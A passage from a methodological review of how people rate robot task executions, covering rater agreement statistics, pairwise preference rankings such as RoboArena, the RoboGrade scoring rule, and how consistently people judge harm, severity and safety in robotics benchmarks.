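A single quality score combines several things, and raters seem to weigh them differently from task to task. Genua and colleagues compared the raters' average scores with three measurements of each execution. The first, a geometric index of precision, uses 30 good demonstrations to find the directions in which the objects and gripper always kept nearly the same relative position, such as the alignment of a peg with its hole. An execution scores lower on the index if it strays further in those directions than the demonstrations did, while variation in other directions has no effect. The other two are the gripper's path length and average jerk, which is how abruptly its acceleration changes.

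These are the rank correlations for successful executions of five of the tasks. A positive correlation means raters preferred precise, short or smooth executions.

| Task | Successes | Precision | Short path | Low jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 9 | 0.44 | −0.44 | −0.55 |
| Plugging in a charger | 8 | 0.87 | −0.02 | 0.84 |
| Placing a sphere in a bin | 12 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Stacking cubes | 12 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
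| Closing a drawer | 14 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

The peg insertions that raters liked best tended to have longer and jerkier paths. Genua and colleagues explain that the raters were rewarding precise alignment. In one of the less precise successes, the peg missed the hole and pushed against the box before going in. Stopping to line up the peg might avoid this but add some movement. Raters preferred smooth motion for closing a drawer, which requires little alignment.

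The explanation is sensible, but the samples are very small. With nine executions, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.70 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and none of the peg results does. The drawer result of 0.54 is borderline for fourteen executions. It is also hard to separate from the choice of policy, because every drawer execution by one policy had lower jerk than every execution by another, and the raters may have preferred something else about the smoother policy. Plugging in a charger also requires precise alignment, but it gave the opposite result to the peg on smoothness, with a correlation of 0.84. It is too early to conclude that people don't care about smoothness in precise tasks.

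Across all 81 successes, the correlation with the raters' average was 0.61 for precision, 0.42 for a short path and 0.33 for low jerk. The ICC of 0.58 implies that one rater's scores would correlate about 0.74 with the average of the other fourteen. So although the raters disagreed a good deal, a randomly chosen rater would predict the others' average better than any of these measurements.

The engineers' labels also depended on the task. Valle and colleagues measured how unsteady the gripper's speed was. When the robot picked up an object, steadier motion correlated with higher quality for all three policies (0.56 to 0.70). When it moved one object near another, the correlations were weaker, from 0.07 to 0.42.

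Part of the reason was a rule in the rubric that had the engineers mark down executions that left the moved object in a different orientation, since an open bottle, for example, might spill. A robot could therefore move smoothly and still get a low label. When Valle and colleagues left out the executions marked low for this reason, the three correlations rose from 0.07 to 0.26, from 0.38 to 0.48 and from 0.42 to 0.44. Raters without that rule might well have called the same executions good.

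Experts can weigh these qualities in similar ways without writing down a formula. Liu and colleagues first combined completion, smoothness, collisions and time into a score with hand-chosen weights, which had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the experts' average. They then asked experts to rank small batches of videos, and a search program adjusted the weights to match those rankings. On executions not used in the adjustment, the correlation rose to 0.90, about as high as the 0.91 between one expert and the rest. This suggests that the experts weighed the criteria in much the same way, and that the hand-chosen weights differed from theirs. The 0.78 deserves some caution because, in a separate test, another hand-weighted score built from the same kinds of measurement correlated only 0.36 with the adjusted one.

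### Speed, smoothness and naturalness on their own

All three studies measured agreement on an overall verdict. Separate scores for speed, smoothness and precision would show where raters disagree, but few robotics papers report agreement on each one.

Raters agree most on speed, provided they measure it in seconds. In Ng and colleagues' tests of a motorised endoscope on tissue outside the body, three people timed successful attempts from video. The single-rater ICC was 0.994 for 48 attempts in one group and 0.956 for 76 attempts in another. Agreement about successful attempts can therefore be very high when raters share a clear measure. But people who agree that an attempt took 40 seconds may still disagree about whether that was too slow.

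People seem to find it harder to agree on efficiency, which involves that kind of judgement. In *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021), four people answered two questions about a robot moving among people. Each pair scored at least 609 of the same scenes, and their agreement was measured with a kappa that gives partial credit for close scores. Agreement was generally lower on the question that involved reaching the goal efficiently, although most pairs were still in the range that Landis and Koch call "substantial". The paper suggests that people have different ideas about how a robot should move to be efficient. One person might want it to take the direct route, and another might want it to go around.

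*RoboTrustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the criteria further. Three people scored 1,260 videos from 1 to 5 on up to 13 criteria, including whether the robot completed the task, whether it touched the object in a plausible way and how sharp the picture was. AI models generated the videos, so the results may not carry over to real robots. The raters agreed more about whether the robot had completed the task, or the requested action, than about picture quality. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the more explicit criteria for completion, and note that nearly all the videos scored high for picture quality, which left little variation for the raters to agree on. Agreement on smoothness could look poor for the same reason if all the robots move smoothly.

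In studies of humanlike movement, people rate less tangible qualities. For the survey in *Assessing Similarity Measures for the Evaluation of Human-Robot Motion Correspondence* (2024), people watch a robot copy a human movement and answer nine questions on 1-to-5 scales. These scales include "choppy" to "smooth", "fake" to "natural" and moving "rigidly" to "elegantly". If two people disagree about smoothness, the robot's recorded jerk can help to show who noticed more, so low agreement would point to inattentive raters. Elegance has no such measurement, and low agreement about it might reflect ordinary differences in taste.

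### How many raters are enough

Where raters' errors are independent, averaging their scores makes up for a good deal of disagreement. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the ICC of 0.58 among Genua and colleagues' successes gives:

| Raters per execution | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.91 |
| 15 | 0.95 |

The first few raters improve reliability the most. For 1,000 executions, going from one rater to three adds 2,000 ratings and raises reliability by 0.23, while going from five to fifteen adds 10,000 ratings and raises it by 0.08. Three raters may be enough to compare policies that differ clearly in quality, but five to seven would be safer for ranking individual successes. If a single rater's reliability were about 0.88, as it was for Liu and colleagues' experts, three raters would reach 0.96.

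The formula works as intended only if the same people score every execution. In that case, a harsh rater lowers every average equally and the ranking doesn't change. If different people score different executions, as often happens with crowd workers, an execution can rank low because it happened to get harsh raters. The ICC that Genua and colleagues use counts differences in harshness as disagreement, so some of the gap between 0.58 and 1 may come from raters who rank the executions alike but use different parts of the scale. Adjusting each rater's scores to a common average would remove much of that disagreement without any extra ratings.

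### What an average hides

Averaging scores can't resolve a disagreement about what good execution is. Fifteen raters might, for example, watch two robots put a glass on a shelf. One robot is quick but bumps the shelf, and the other is slow and careful. Raters who care most about speed would give the quick robot 5 and the careful one 2, and raters who care most about gentleness would do the reverse.

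| Panel | Quick robot | Careful robot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 favour speed, 5 favour gentleness | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 favour speed, 10 favour gentleness | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Which robot wins depends on who is on the panel, even though every rater saw the same thing and scored it consistently. The averages also hide the split between raters. No one on either panel gave a 3 or a 4, so a mean of 3 or 4 is misleading when it is read as mild approval. A third robot that everyone thought was fairly good would get the same 4.0 as the favourite.

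Raters can disagree about what counts as poor execution even when their average scores have a reliability of 0.95. That figure predicts how closely another fifteen raters from the same population would reproduce the averages. If two-thirds of that population cares most about speed, large panels will keep preferring the quick robot, and the reliability will be high. People in a hospital or a home with small children might still want the careful one.

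Asking people to score the same execution twice helps distinguish differences in standards from careless scoring. In *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation*, each of the four raters scored 200 scenes a second time. On the question that produced more agreement, each rater's two sets of scores matched at the level that Landis and Koch call "almost perfect", while different raters mostly matched only at the "substantial" level, and one pair fell below it. If carelessness were the only cause, the raters would have disagreed with themselves about as much as with each other. So at least some of the difference between raters was stable, and more ratings from the same people would not have removed it.

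## Choosing the better of two executions

Raters who use a scale differently may still agree on which of two executions was better. In two studies where people independently judged the same pairs, two people made the same choice about 86% to 88% of the time. But in most comparisons of robots, only one person judges each pair, so the results show which policy people tend to prefer but not how often they would disagree.

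### One comparison, step by step

*RoboArena* compares policies on physical robot arms at seven academic institutions. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and sends only their network addresses, so the evaluator doesn't know which policies they are. The evaluator arranges objects in front of the robot, writes an instruction, and runs the first policy until it finishes or time runs out. The evaluator then restores the scene as closely as possible and runs the second policy.

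The evaluator gives each execution a progress score from 0 to 100 for the furthest point it reached, says which one was better, and explains why in writing. Evaluators have no rubric for the preference, so they decide for themselves what makes one execution better.

The 2025 study collected 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. After each comparison, evaluators also ran and scored the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 executions (612 × 7). The policies' average progress scores across all these executions provided a reference ranking. By July 2026, the project's public data covered 3,883 sessions and 10,783 executions, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026).

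Evaluators sometimes gave two executions the same progress score but still preferred one. In one comparison, both robots closed a drawer most of the way, but one went straight to it while the other first moved towards some plastic food. In another, both earned full marks for taking an object out of a bowl, but the evaluator preferred the robot that put the object down beside the bowl, which seemed more natural. Other evaluators favoured the robot that moved faster or more decisively, or that succeeded on the first try.

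Such cases are a minority. Preferences and progress scores conflicted in 11% of the 612 comparisons (about 67), including cases where the evaluator preferred the execution with the lower score. They matched in the other 89%, partly because the same person gave both at the same time, so the 89% doesn't show that one person's scores would predict another's preferences.

### From choices to a ranking

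The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into a score for each policy. For policies A and B, its formula is:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

If A wins three out of four comparisons with B, their scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. If B wins two out of three comparisons with C, their scores differ by ln 2, or about 0.69. A is therefore about 1.79 ahead of C, and the model predicts that A would win six out of seven comparisons with C, even if nobody has compared them. Evaluators in different cities can therefore contribute to one ranking.

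The model assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions, but *RoboArena* evaluators invent their own tasks. If a task is so hard that both policies fail, or so easy that both succeed, the result gives little evidence of which policy is better. A policy can also be good at one kind of task and bad at another. The strongest policy in the pool usually beat its rivals at picking up objects and handling cloth, but did worse than them at using tools and opening drawers.

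*RoboArena* therefore sorts comparisons into hidden types of task. Each type has a difficulty, and each policy has an adjustment for each type. The chance that a policy manages a task of a given type is

1 / (1 + e^−(policy's score + adjustment − difficulty))

and A wins if A manages the task and B doesn't. The model averages this over the types. It estimates all the numbers from the evaluators' choices, so nobody has to label the tasks.

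Suppose A has a score of 1, B has a score of 0, and neither has an adjustment. On a task of difficulty 0, A alone succeeds 37% of the time and B alone 13% of the time, so exactly one succeeds in half of all attempts. On a task of difficulty 4, A alone succeeds 4.7% of the time and B alone 1.7%. A still wins about 2.7 times as often as B, but exactly one succeeds in only about 6% of attempts. Difficulty thus affects how informative a comparison is, while the adjustments allow the favourite to vary by type of task. With these additions, the ranking from choices matched the reference ranking better than plain Bradley–Terry did.

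### Why a stable ranking doesn't show agreement

*RoboArena* did not measure agreement between evaluators, because only one evaluator judged each comparison. Its ranking became accurate within about 100 comparisons, but a ranking can be stable even if individuals often disagree.

Suppose every evaluator has a 60% chance of preferring A's execution to B's, whichever pair they see. Two evaluators watching the same pair would agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Yet after 300 comparisons, A would have a more than 99.9% chance of being ahead. The disagreements cancel out, as rater errors do in an average score.

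The match with the reference ranking doesn't show that evaluators agree either, because the same evaluators supplied the progress scores behind it. In a more independent check, NVIDIA reports that ranking policies by success rate in its simulated benchmark gives much the same order. This is good evidence that the ranking reflects real differences between policies, but it doesn't show how often two evaluators would pick the same execution.

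Rankings also depend on which comparisons evaluators complete. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some volunteer teams often left assigned *RoboArena* evaluations unfinished, and that the leaderboard now marks policies with few evaluations. Unfinished evaluations could bias the ranking if teams tend to abandon comparisons when a policy they favour is doing badly, though hiding the policies' names makes this harder.

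Other large projects also use one judge per comparison, or don't report agreement. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,749 comparisons from crowd workers, who watched two simulated executions side by side and described each before choosing. Workers first had to judge at least eight of ten test pairs correctly. Because these pairs had obvious winners, passing shows that workers were paying attention, but not that they would agree about close pairs. The account of this human evaluation gives no figure for agreement between workers. *The Imitator Game* (2026) divided 20,000 comparisons, including 5,000 of executions on physical robots, among ten volunteers. One person judged each comparison, and an agreement statistic is planned for a later version.

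### When people judge the same pairs

To test agreement directly, Navasardyan and colleagues had two annotators independently compare 200 pairs of videos of physical robots. Each pair showed two attempts at the same task in the same setup. The annotators saw the instruction and the videos but no scores or labels, and they agreed on 88% of the pairs. If they always had to pick a winner and chose each side about equally often, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76.

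In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with three annotators and simulated robots. The annotators judged 200 pairs of executions from a standard set of simulated tasks and another 200 from a simulator built to match a physical two-armed robot. They were given written criteria covering smoothness, continuity, task completion and control of force, and they could not call a tie. All three made the same choice for 78.5% of the first 200 pairs and 80.0% of the second 200.

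Unanimity among three people is a stricter test than agreement between two. If three people choose between two options and aren't unanimous, two of them agree and the third differs, so one of the three possible pairings still agrees. Average agreement between two annotators was therefore

0.785 + 0.215/3 = 0.857 and 0.800 + 0.200/3 = 0.867

or about 86% and 87%. With chance agreement at about 50%, kappa is roughly 0.71 and 0.73.

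Some of these choices were presumably easy, because in 67 of each set's 200 pairs one robot succeeded and the other failed. If the annotators agreed on all of those, they agreed on 78% of the remaining pairs in the first set and 80% in the second. If they disagreed on any of the easy pairs, those percentages would be higher. So two people usually made the same choice even when both robots succeeded or both failed.

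### Comparing people with a scoring rule

Navasardyan and colleagues also compared their annotators' choices with the score that *RoboGrade* assigns to each execution:

score = base − harm − retries − 1 if the robot can no longer finish

The score starts at 5 for a completed task, or at 4 times the share of steps achieved for an incomplete one. It loses 0.5 for minor harm or 2 for severe harm, and another 0.5 for one or two retries or 1 for three or more. The minimum score is 0, or 1 if the robot made any progress. Navasardyan and colleagues chose these weights using people's feedback on other executions, and the two annotators took no part in that.

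On average, an annotator preferred the higher-scoring execution in 80% of the 200 pairs, and the two annotators agreed with each other in 88%. Although these figures are close, the score sometimes went against both annotators. The annotators disagreed on about 24 pairs, and on each of those the score could match only one of them. Assuming there were no ties, the score must have matched both annotators on about 148 of the other 176 pairs to average 160 matches out of 200. On the remaining 28 or so, both annotators preferred the execution with the lower score.

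Such cases have at least two possible explanations. Both annotators may have overlooked the same brief retry or harmful event, a shared mistake that counts as agreement in the 88%. Or the rule may be incomplete, because the annotators cared about speed, which affects the score only when the slower robot needs more retries.

The same score can be compared with the choices of *RoboArena* evaluators:

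| Outcome of the two executions | Evaluator's choice | Score gave the same result |
|---|---|---|
| One succeeded, one failed | Any | 91% |
| Both failed | Tie | 85% |
| Both failed | Preferred one | 45% |
| Both succeeded | Tie | 35% |
| Both succeeded with equal progress scores | Preferred one | 70% |

The 9% of mismatches in the first row came from the two projects defining success differently. When both robots failed, the rule reproduced fewer than half of the evaluators' preferences. The rule can also produce a tie, so this isn't worse than guessing. Evaluators sometimes gave credit for reaching towards the right object, but the rule gives none until the robot completes a step.

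A rule that counted only progress would reproduce 83% of ties between two successes, so the deductions for harm and retries made ties much harder to predict. But when evaluators preferred one of two successes with equal progress scores, the deductions raised the match with their preferences from 20% to 70%. Evaluators may have noticed small errors but often thought them too minor to decide the comparison, or they may have noticed the errors in some comparisons and missed them in others.

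These percentages show how often a rule matches people's preferences, not how often people agree with one another. A mismatch could come from a poor rule or from an evaluator whose choice others wouldn't share, and *RoboArena* has no second evaluator to show which. The rule's 45% on preferences between two failures would be respectable if a second evaluator would have reproduced only 55% of them, but poor if that evaluator would have reproduced 90%.

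### One reviewer's rankings

To find out which errors matter most to people, Navasardyan and colleagues asked one reviewer to rank 10 to 15 executions of each of three tasks. The reviewer always put successes above failures. Within each group, these were the average rank correlations between the reviewer's order and other ways of ordering the executions:

| Ordered by | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
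| Fewer retries | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Less severe harm | 0.27 | −0.17 |
| More steps achieved | – | 0.45 |
| *RoboGrade* score | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Among successful executions, the number of retries predicted this reviewer's ranking better than the full score did, apparently because the full score includes a deduction for harm, to which this reviewer gave little weight.

That may not be true of people in general. If about eight executions of each task were successes, an average correlation of up to about 0.4 could easily arise by chance, so 0.27 is compatible with no relationship. The 0.78 is too large to attribute to chance, but retries also take time, so a reviewer who cared only about speed might produce the same ranking. The harmful events may also have been mostly minor, in which case the result doesn't show how the reviewer would judge an execution that broke a plate.

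The main limitation is that these rankings come from one person. They show that someone can care much more about retries than about harm, but not how common that is. Asking five people to rank the same executions would take little effort and would be a much better way to find out than asking one person to rank five times as many.

### Do people agree more on choices than on scores?

Choices should produce more agreement than scores when raters differ mainly in harshness. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) tested this with judgements of images rather than robots. Annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81%. Individual annotators' rankings correlated modestly better with the group's when they made choices (0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave scores (0.71 to 0.87).

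No study in robotics seems to have asked the same people to judge the same executions both ways and reported agreement for each. A rough comparison is still possible, because agreement on scores implies some level of agreement on order. If scores follow a bell curve and two raters' scores have a correlation of r, they will put a random pair in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where the arcsine is in radians. Using the single-rater ICCs for r gives:

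| Raters | Executions | Two raters agree on the better one |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' ten experts, scoring | Successes and failures | About 84% (estimated) |
| Genua and colleagues' fifteen raters, scoring | Successes and failures | About 81% (estimated) |
| The same fifteen raters, scoring | Successes only | About 70% (estimated) |
| Navasardyan and colleagues' two annotators, choosing | Varied pairs | 88% |
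| Wang and colleagues' three annotators, choosing | A third of pairs with different outcomes | 86% and 87% |
| The same three annotators, choosing | Pairs with the same outcome | At least 78% and 80% |

The figures for choices are higher, but this doesn't prove that choosing is easier. The ICC may count differences in raters' harshness that don't change how they rank the executions, which would make the estimates too low. The studies may also differ in how many close pairs they included. At most, the comparison suggests that raters still disagree about quality when they don't have to use a scale.

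Making people choose also has a drawback. Someone who sees no difference must guess, and two people who guess will disagree half the time. Wang and colleagues' annotators disagreed on about 14% of judgements. This could mean that they had opposite preferences for 14% of the pairs, or equally that they saw no difference in about 28% of the pairs and agreed on the rest. Only the first would be a disagreement about what good execution is, but forced choices can't distinguish between the two.

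### What a tie means

Allowing ties would help separate indifference from disagreement, but a tie can mean several things. Both robots may have done equally well, or both may have failed completely. The rater may have been unable to decide because one robot was quicker and the other gentler, or may not have looked closely. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, some annotators never called a tie, and one called ties for 25.7% of pairs. Those who called more ties tended to agree less with the group, which suggests that some were missing differences that others could see.

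Research on language models gives mixed evidence about whether ties indicate equal ability. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied websites where people compare two models' answers. Ties were 37% more likely than usual for very easy questions and 35% more likely for the most objective ones, while the gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered. But *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found fewer ties between models with a larger gap between them (correlation −0.575).

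These results may be compatible. Tang and colleagues looked at individual comparisons, where the question has a large effect. The other analysis used tie rates over hundreds of comparisons for each pair of models, so differences between questions largely average out. For a robot, the equivalent of the very easy question might be moving a block a few centimetres, which two policies of quite different ability could both do perfectly.

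The choice of what to do with ties can change the result considerably. Suppose A wins 12 comparisons with B, B wins 8, and 80 are ties:

| Treatment of ties | A's share of wins | Gap in Bradley–Terry scores |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 12 of 20, or 60% | 0.41 |
| Count each as half a win for both | 52 of 100, or 52% | 0.08 |

Leaving out the ties, as Jangir and colleagues do when they fit their ranking, makes A look clearly better, although people usually saw no difference. Counting each tie as half a win for each policy makes the two look nearly equal, which is misleading if most of the ties came from tasks that were too easy. *RoboArena* instead estimates the chance of a tie separately. For these two policies alone, that method would keep A's 12-to-8 advantage and predict that most comparisons end in ties.

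*RoboArena* and *The Imitator Game* both collect scores as well as choices, which makes ties easier to interpret. If a rater calls a tie and gives both executions full marks, the task was probably too easy to separate the policies, and if both get zero, it was probably too hard.

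## Judging harm and safety

Suppose a robot carries a mug of hot tea past someone sitting at a table and spills a little on the tabletop. People asked whether this was safe could be judging whether a harmful event occurred, how severe it was, whether the risk of carrying hot tea so close to a person was acceptable, or whether the person felt safe. They can agree on one of these and disagree on another. For example, they may all agree that the robot spilled tea and that the spill was minor, but disagree about whether it should have taken that route.

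In the few studies that measured agreement, people agreed almost perfectly on whether a specified harm had occurred and well on how a robot should respond to a hazard, but most of the cases were clear-cut. There is less evidence on whether people agree about how severe a harm is. People can also differ in how safe they feel without any of them being wrong.

### Whether a harmful event occurred

In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had AI models control a simulated robot arm in household scenes that contained a hazard, such as a cat in the path of a microwave door. Three graduate students with some background in safety and robotics independently watched videos of 100 executions. They saw the instruction and a description of the harm, and answered only whether that harm had occurred. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.96, and their majority answer matched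 the simulator's record for 98 of the 100 videos. In one of the other two, a wine bottle stuck out over the edge of a cabinet by only a few millimetres. In the other, the robot's arm blocked the view of a tissue box next to a lit candle, and the students assumed a contact that the simulator had not recorded.

The students had an easier task than most raters because they had a description of the harm to look for. The two annotators who compared pairs of videos for *RoboGrade* had no such description and sometimes overlooked a brief harmful event. The description also defined what counted as harm, which in some of the poisoning scenes included leaving medicine beside a child's toys, even though nobody had swallowed anything. Raters without that definition might reasonably have called this a risk instead.

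Even people who know the safety requirement can miss a violation on video. For *SafeStage* (2026), a set of safety tests for simulated robots, reviewers labelled 240 videos as safe or unsafe, and an automatic evaluator judged the same executions using data from the simulator. Measured against the reviewers' labels, the evaluator had a precision of 95.81% and a recall of 98.77%. Those percentages are consistent with 160 executions that both called unsafe, seven that only the evaluator did and two that only the reviewers did. The evaluator may have recorded more violations because brief contacts and small violations of clearance are hard to see, as *SafeStage* warns. These figures compare people with a program, so they don't show how often two reviewers would agree.

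People agree less on when a danger begins and ends. Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HomeSafe-Bench*, collected 438 simulated and AI-generated videos of household robots doing something dangerous. Two annotators marked five moments in each. For the 235 videos that both considered valid, agreement was as follows:

| Moment | Single-rater ICC | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| The robot starts heading towards danger | 0.45 | 1.09 seconds |
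| Harm becomes highly probable | 0.77 | 0.80 seconds |
| Last chance to intervene | 0.80 | 0.62 seconds |
| The harm occurs | 0.40 | 1.94 seconds |
| The action ends | 0.61 | 1.33 seconds |

The annotators differed most about when the harm occurred, which is surprising because that ought to be the easiest moment to see. One possible reason is that they were supposed to mark the final frame when a hazard, such as a sealed container going into a microwave, didn't lead to an accident before the video ended. If one annotator thought the accident had already happened and the other didn't, their answers could be several seconds apart.

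These differences matter when testing a system meant to stop a robot in time. If two people disagree by 0.6 seconds about the last moment to intervene, a warning that comes between those two moments would be in time according to one person and too late according to the other.

### How severe it was

*RoboGrade* rates harm as minor or severe. Minor harm has no lasting effect: a bump, a small spill that stays in one patch, or a drop that leaves the object intact and within the robot's reach. Severe harm has an effect the robot can't undo. It includes damage, a large spill, an object lost from the workspace, a robot that gets stuck after a collision, and any contact the robot initiates with a person.

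The rules leave some cases open. Suppose a robot spills water while filling a glass from a jug, leaving a hand-sized puddle that slowly spreads. A rater who thinks the water stayed in one small patch will call the spill minor and deduct half a point, for a score of 4.5, while one who thinks it spread over the table will call it severe and deduct two points, for a score of 3. The score may even depend on when the recording stops, because a spill is also severe if it reaches the floor or an electrical device.

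Severity in *RoboGrade* also depends partly on luck. Navasardyan and colleagues describe two attempts at placing three rings. In both, the robot completes five of the six steps but drops the last ring and doesn't finish. In one attempt, the ring lands on the table within reach, and the attempt scores 2.83. In the other, the ring falls off the table, which counts as severe harm and makes finishing impossible, so the attempt gets the minimum score of 1. Someone judging how carefully the robot held the ring might rate the two attempts the same.

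Pu and colleagues use four levels instead, which depend on the medical care a person would need or the cost of repairing the damage. The two scales can put the same events in opposite places:

| Event | *RoboGrade* | *HomeSafe-Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper brushes someone's arm and causes no injury | Severe | Lowest level |
| The robot breaks a cheap glass | Severe | Lowest level if the damage costs under 100 yuan |
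| The robot spills a few drops of water, which ruin an expensive document | Severe, because of the damage | Second level or higher, depending on the cost |

The two scales suit different purposes. Treating every contact with a person as severe makes sense when choosing recordings for a robot to learn from, but an insurer would want to know about the injury and the cost.

A scale also has to specify whether raters should judge what happened or what could have happened. One video in *HomeSafe-Bench* shows a robot putting a sealed plastic container into a microwave, which could cause a fire or an explosion. The video is labeled with the lowest severity, yet the instructions that Pu and colleagues gave to AI models for the same scale put fire hazards at the highest level. A rater thinking of a melted container and a rater thinking of a burning kitchen could therefore choose opposite ends of the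 scale. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety research on AI-controlled robots, proposes a five-level scale that explicitly includes near misses. Its fourth level covers actual injuries that aren't severe and imminent risks of physical harm that require someone or something to step in. *RoboGrade*, by contrast, deducts nothing for a near miss.

Agreement on severity is less clear than agreement on events. Pu and colleagues describe their two annotators' agreement on categories, which include severity, as strong. But 238 of the 438 videos went back for new annotations because the two had chosen different categories or marked a moment at times too far apart. Some of these videos may have differed only in timing, so the count doesn't show how often the annotators disagreed about severity. *RoboGrade*'s figure for severity doesn't show how often people disagree either, because it compares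 an AI model's draft with the corrected label.

### Whether the risk was acceptable

A record without harmful events doesn't establish that a robot is safe. Liu and colleagues had experts consider visible collisions when scoring execution quality, but they don't treat this as "a complete safety certification". A camera can't show how hard a gripper is squeezing, and a short record reveals little about rare accidents. A robot with a 3% chance of harming something in each execution would still complete 100 executions without harm about 5% of the time (0.97^100). So after 100 harmless executions, a harm rate of nearly 3% remains plausible, and someone has to decide whether that is low enough for the kind of harm involved.

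For several benchmarks, people make a related judgement about whether a robot should do something at all. To build Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues generated instructions from real scenes and hospital injury reports, and asked whether each was undesirable in its context (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025). Picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg might be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table. The researchers call desirability subjective, and used a vote to choose the preferred label for the instructions that accompany images. This gives the same label to an instruction that everyone rejects and one that a bare majority rejects.

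The benchmark's best "alignment rate", 84.3%, is how often an AI model following a set of written rules matched the human labels, so it doesn't measure agreement between people. Some of the mismatches may be cases where people would also disagree. In a live demonstration, the model flagged cutting an egg as a violation of its rule against harming living things. Sermanet and colleagues don't count this as an error, because people disagree about using animals for food. They also expect labels to differ between cultures and between places such as factories and hospitals.

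The benchmark's successor, ASIMOV-2.0, excludes scenarios and videos on which raters disagreed too much. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) had five people judge the risk and severity of injury in each written scenario and video. The researchers kept a video only if the five answers about when the last chance to intervene came had a standard deviation below one second. They also required 60% consensus on videos, which means three of the five raters. At least three of five people always agree on a yes/no question if everyone answers, so this threshold could exclude videos only on questions with more possible answers, such as how severe the injury would be.

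For images, Jindal and colleagues asked whether at least one object broke a rule about what the robot could handle, and required 80% consensus that it did. This filtering is reasonable for testing AI models, since it would be unfair to mark a model wrong on a question that divides people. But it means the remaining items can't be used to estimate how often people disagree about safety.

Two benchmarks from 2026 measured agreement between people. Chang and colleagues showed their three students 376 combinations of a scene and an instruction and asked whether carrying out the instruction would "really put a person, an animal or property in danger". All three said yes to the 364 combinations meant to be dangerous and no to the 12 meant to be safe, so kappa was 1.0. The 364 came from only 91 scenes, each with four wordings of the instruction, and the scenes were designed so that completing the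 task would cause harm. One instruction was to put a knife on a baby. Perfect agreement on such cases shows that the benchmark's labels are sound, but not that people would agree about less obvious cases, such as a robot carrying a knife past a baby an arm's length away.

Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, asked a harder question: what should the robot do next? For a single image, it can proceed, refuse, ask for missing information, or proceed with precautions. For a sequence of images, it can also try to recover from a failure or call for human help. Three experts labelled 320 examples without seeing the reference answers:

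| Study and judgement | Raters | What they saw | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues: did this harm occur? | Three graduate students | 100 videos of simulated executions | 0.96 |
| Chang and colleagues: would this be dangerous? | The same three | 376 combinations of an image and an instruction | 1.00 |
| Cui and colleagues: what should the robot do? | Three experts | Single images with a task | 0.84 |
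| Cui and colleagues: what should the robot do? | The same three | Sequences of images with a task | 0.81 |

If the possible responses were equally common in the sample, a kappa of 0.84 with four responses means that two experts chose different ones in about 12% of cases. A kappa of 0.81 with six responses means they did so in about 16%. Kappa doesn't measure how serious those differences were. The experts might have disagreed about whether the robot should slow down or carry on, or about whether it should do the task at all.

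Agreement on the original, unreviewed examples might have been lower. Cui and colleagues started with 1,697 examples, which experts and an AI model checked separately. The experts then rechecked 152 examples that the two had disagreed about or had both judged wrong. They revised 71, removed 65 and left 16 unchanged. If the 320 came from the final collection, many of the most doubtful examples had already been revised or removed. Cui and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.98 between two people, but they were grading AI models' answers against a reference answer, so they didn't have to decide for themselves what was safe.

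Judgements about harm and safety combine an estimate of the risk with a view about how much risk is tolerable. Suppose two people disagree about letting a robot carry hot tea past a toddler. Both would accept at most one spill in 500 trips, but one expects a spill every 50 trips and the other every 1,000. Counting spills over several thousand trips would settle their disagreement. If instead both expect one spill in 1,000 trips but only one finds that acceptable, counting won't help. Researchers could tell these two kinds of disagreement apart by asking raters how likely they think the harm is before asking whether the robot should go ahead.

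### Whether the person felt safe

The most familiar measure of perceived safety is part of the Godspeed questionnaire, which Bartneck, Kulić and colleagues published in 2009. After meeting a robot or watching it move, people rate their own emotional state on three five-point scales: anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent (at rest) to surprised. They don't rate whether the robot was dangerous.

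Studies that use questionnaires often report Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether each person's answers to related questions go together, for example whether those who say they are anxious also say they are agitated. It does not measure agreement between people, so it can be high even if half the participants are terrified and the other half are at ease.

These feelings depend on how the robot moves and on people's past experience. Kulić and Croft (2007) showed 36 people a robot arm moving at different speeds. Fast movements tended to make people more anxious, but less so when the arm followed a path planned to reduce the danger of a collision. Takayama and Pantofaru (2009) measured how close 30 people were willing to be to a robot. Those who had worked with robots or owned pets kept a smaller distance.

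Evidence about culture mostly concerns attitudes to robots in general, which don't determine how safe someone will feel when a particular robot arm swings past. In a 2007 survey of 467 people from seven countries, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues found that Americans had the most positive attitudes and Mexicans the most negative. Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half of the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of a robot dog, so the survey doesn't represent whole countries.

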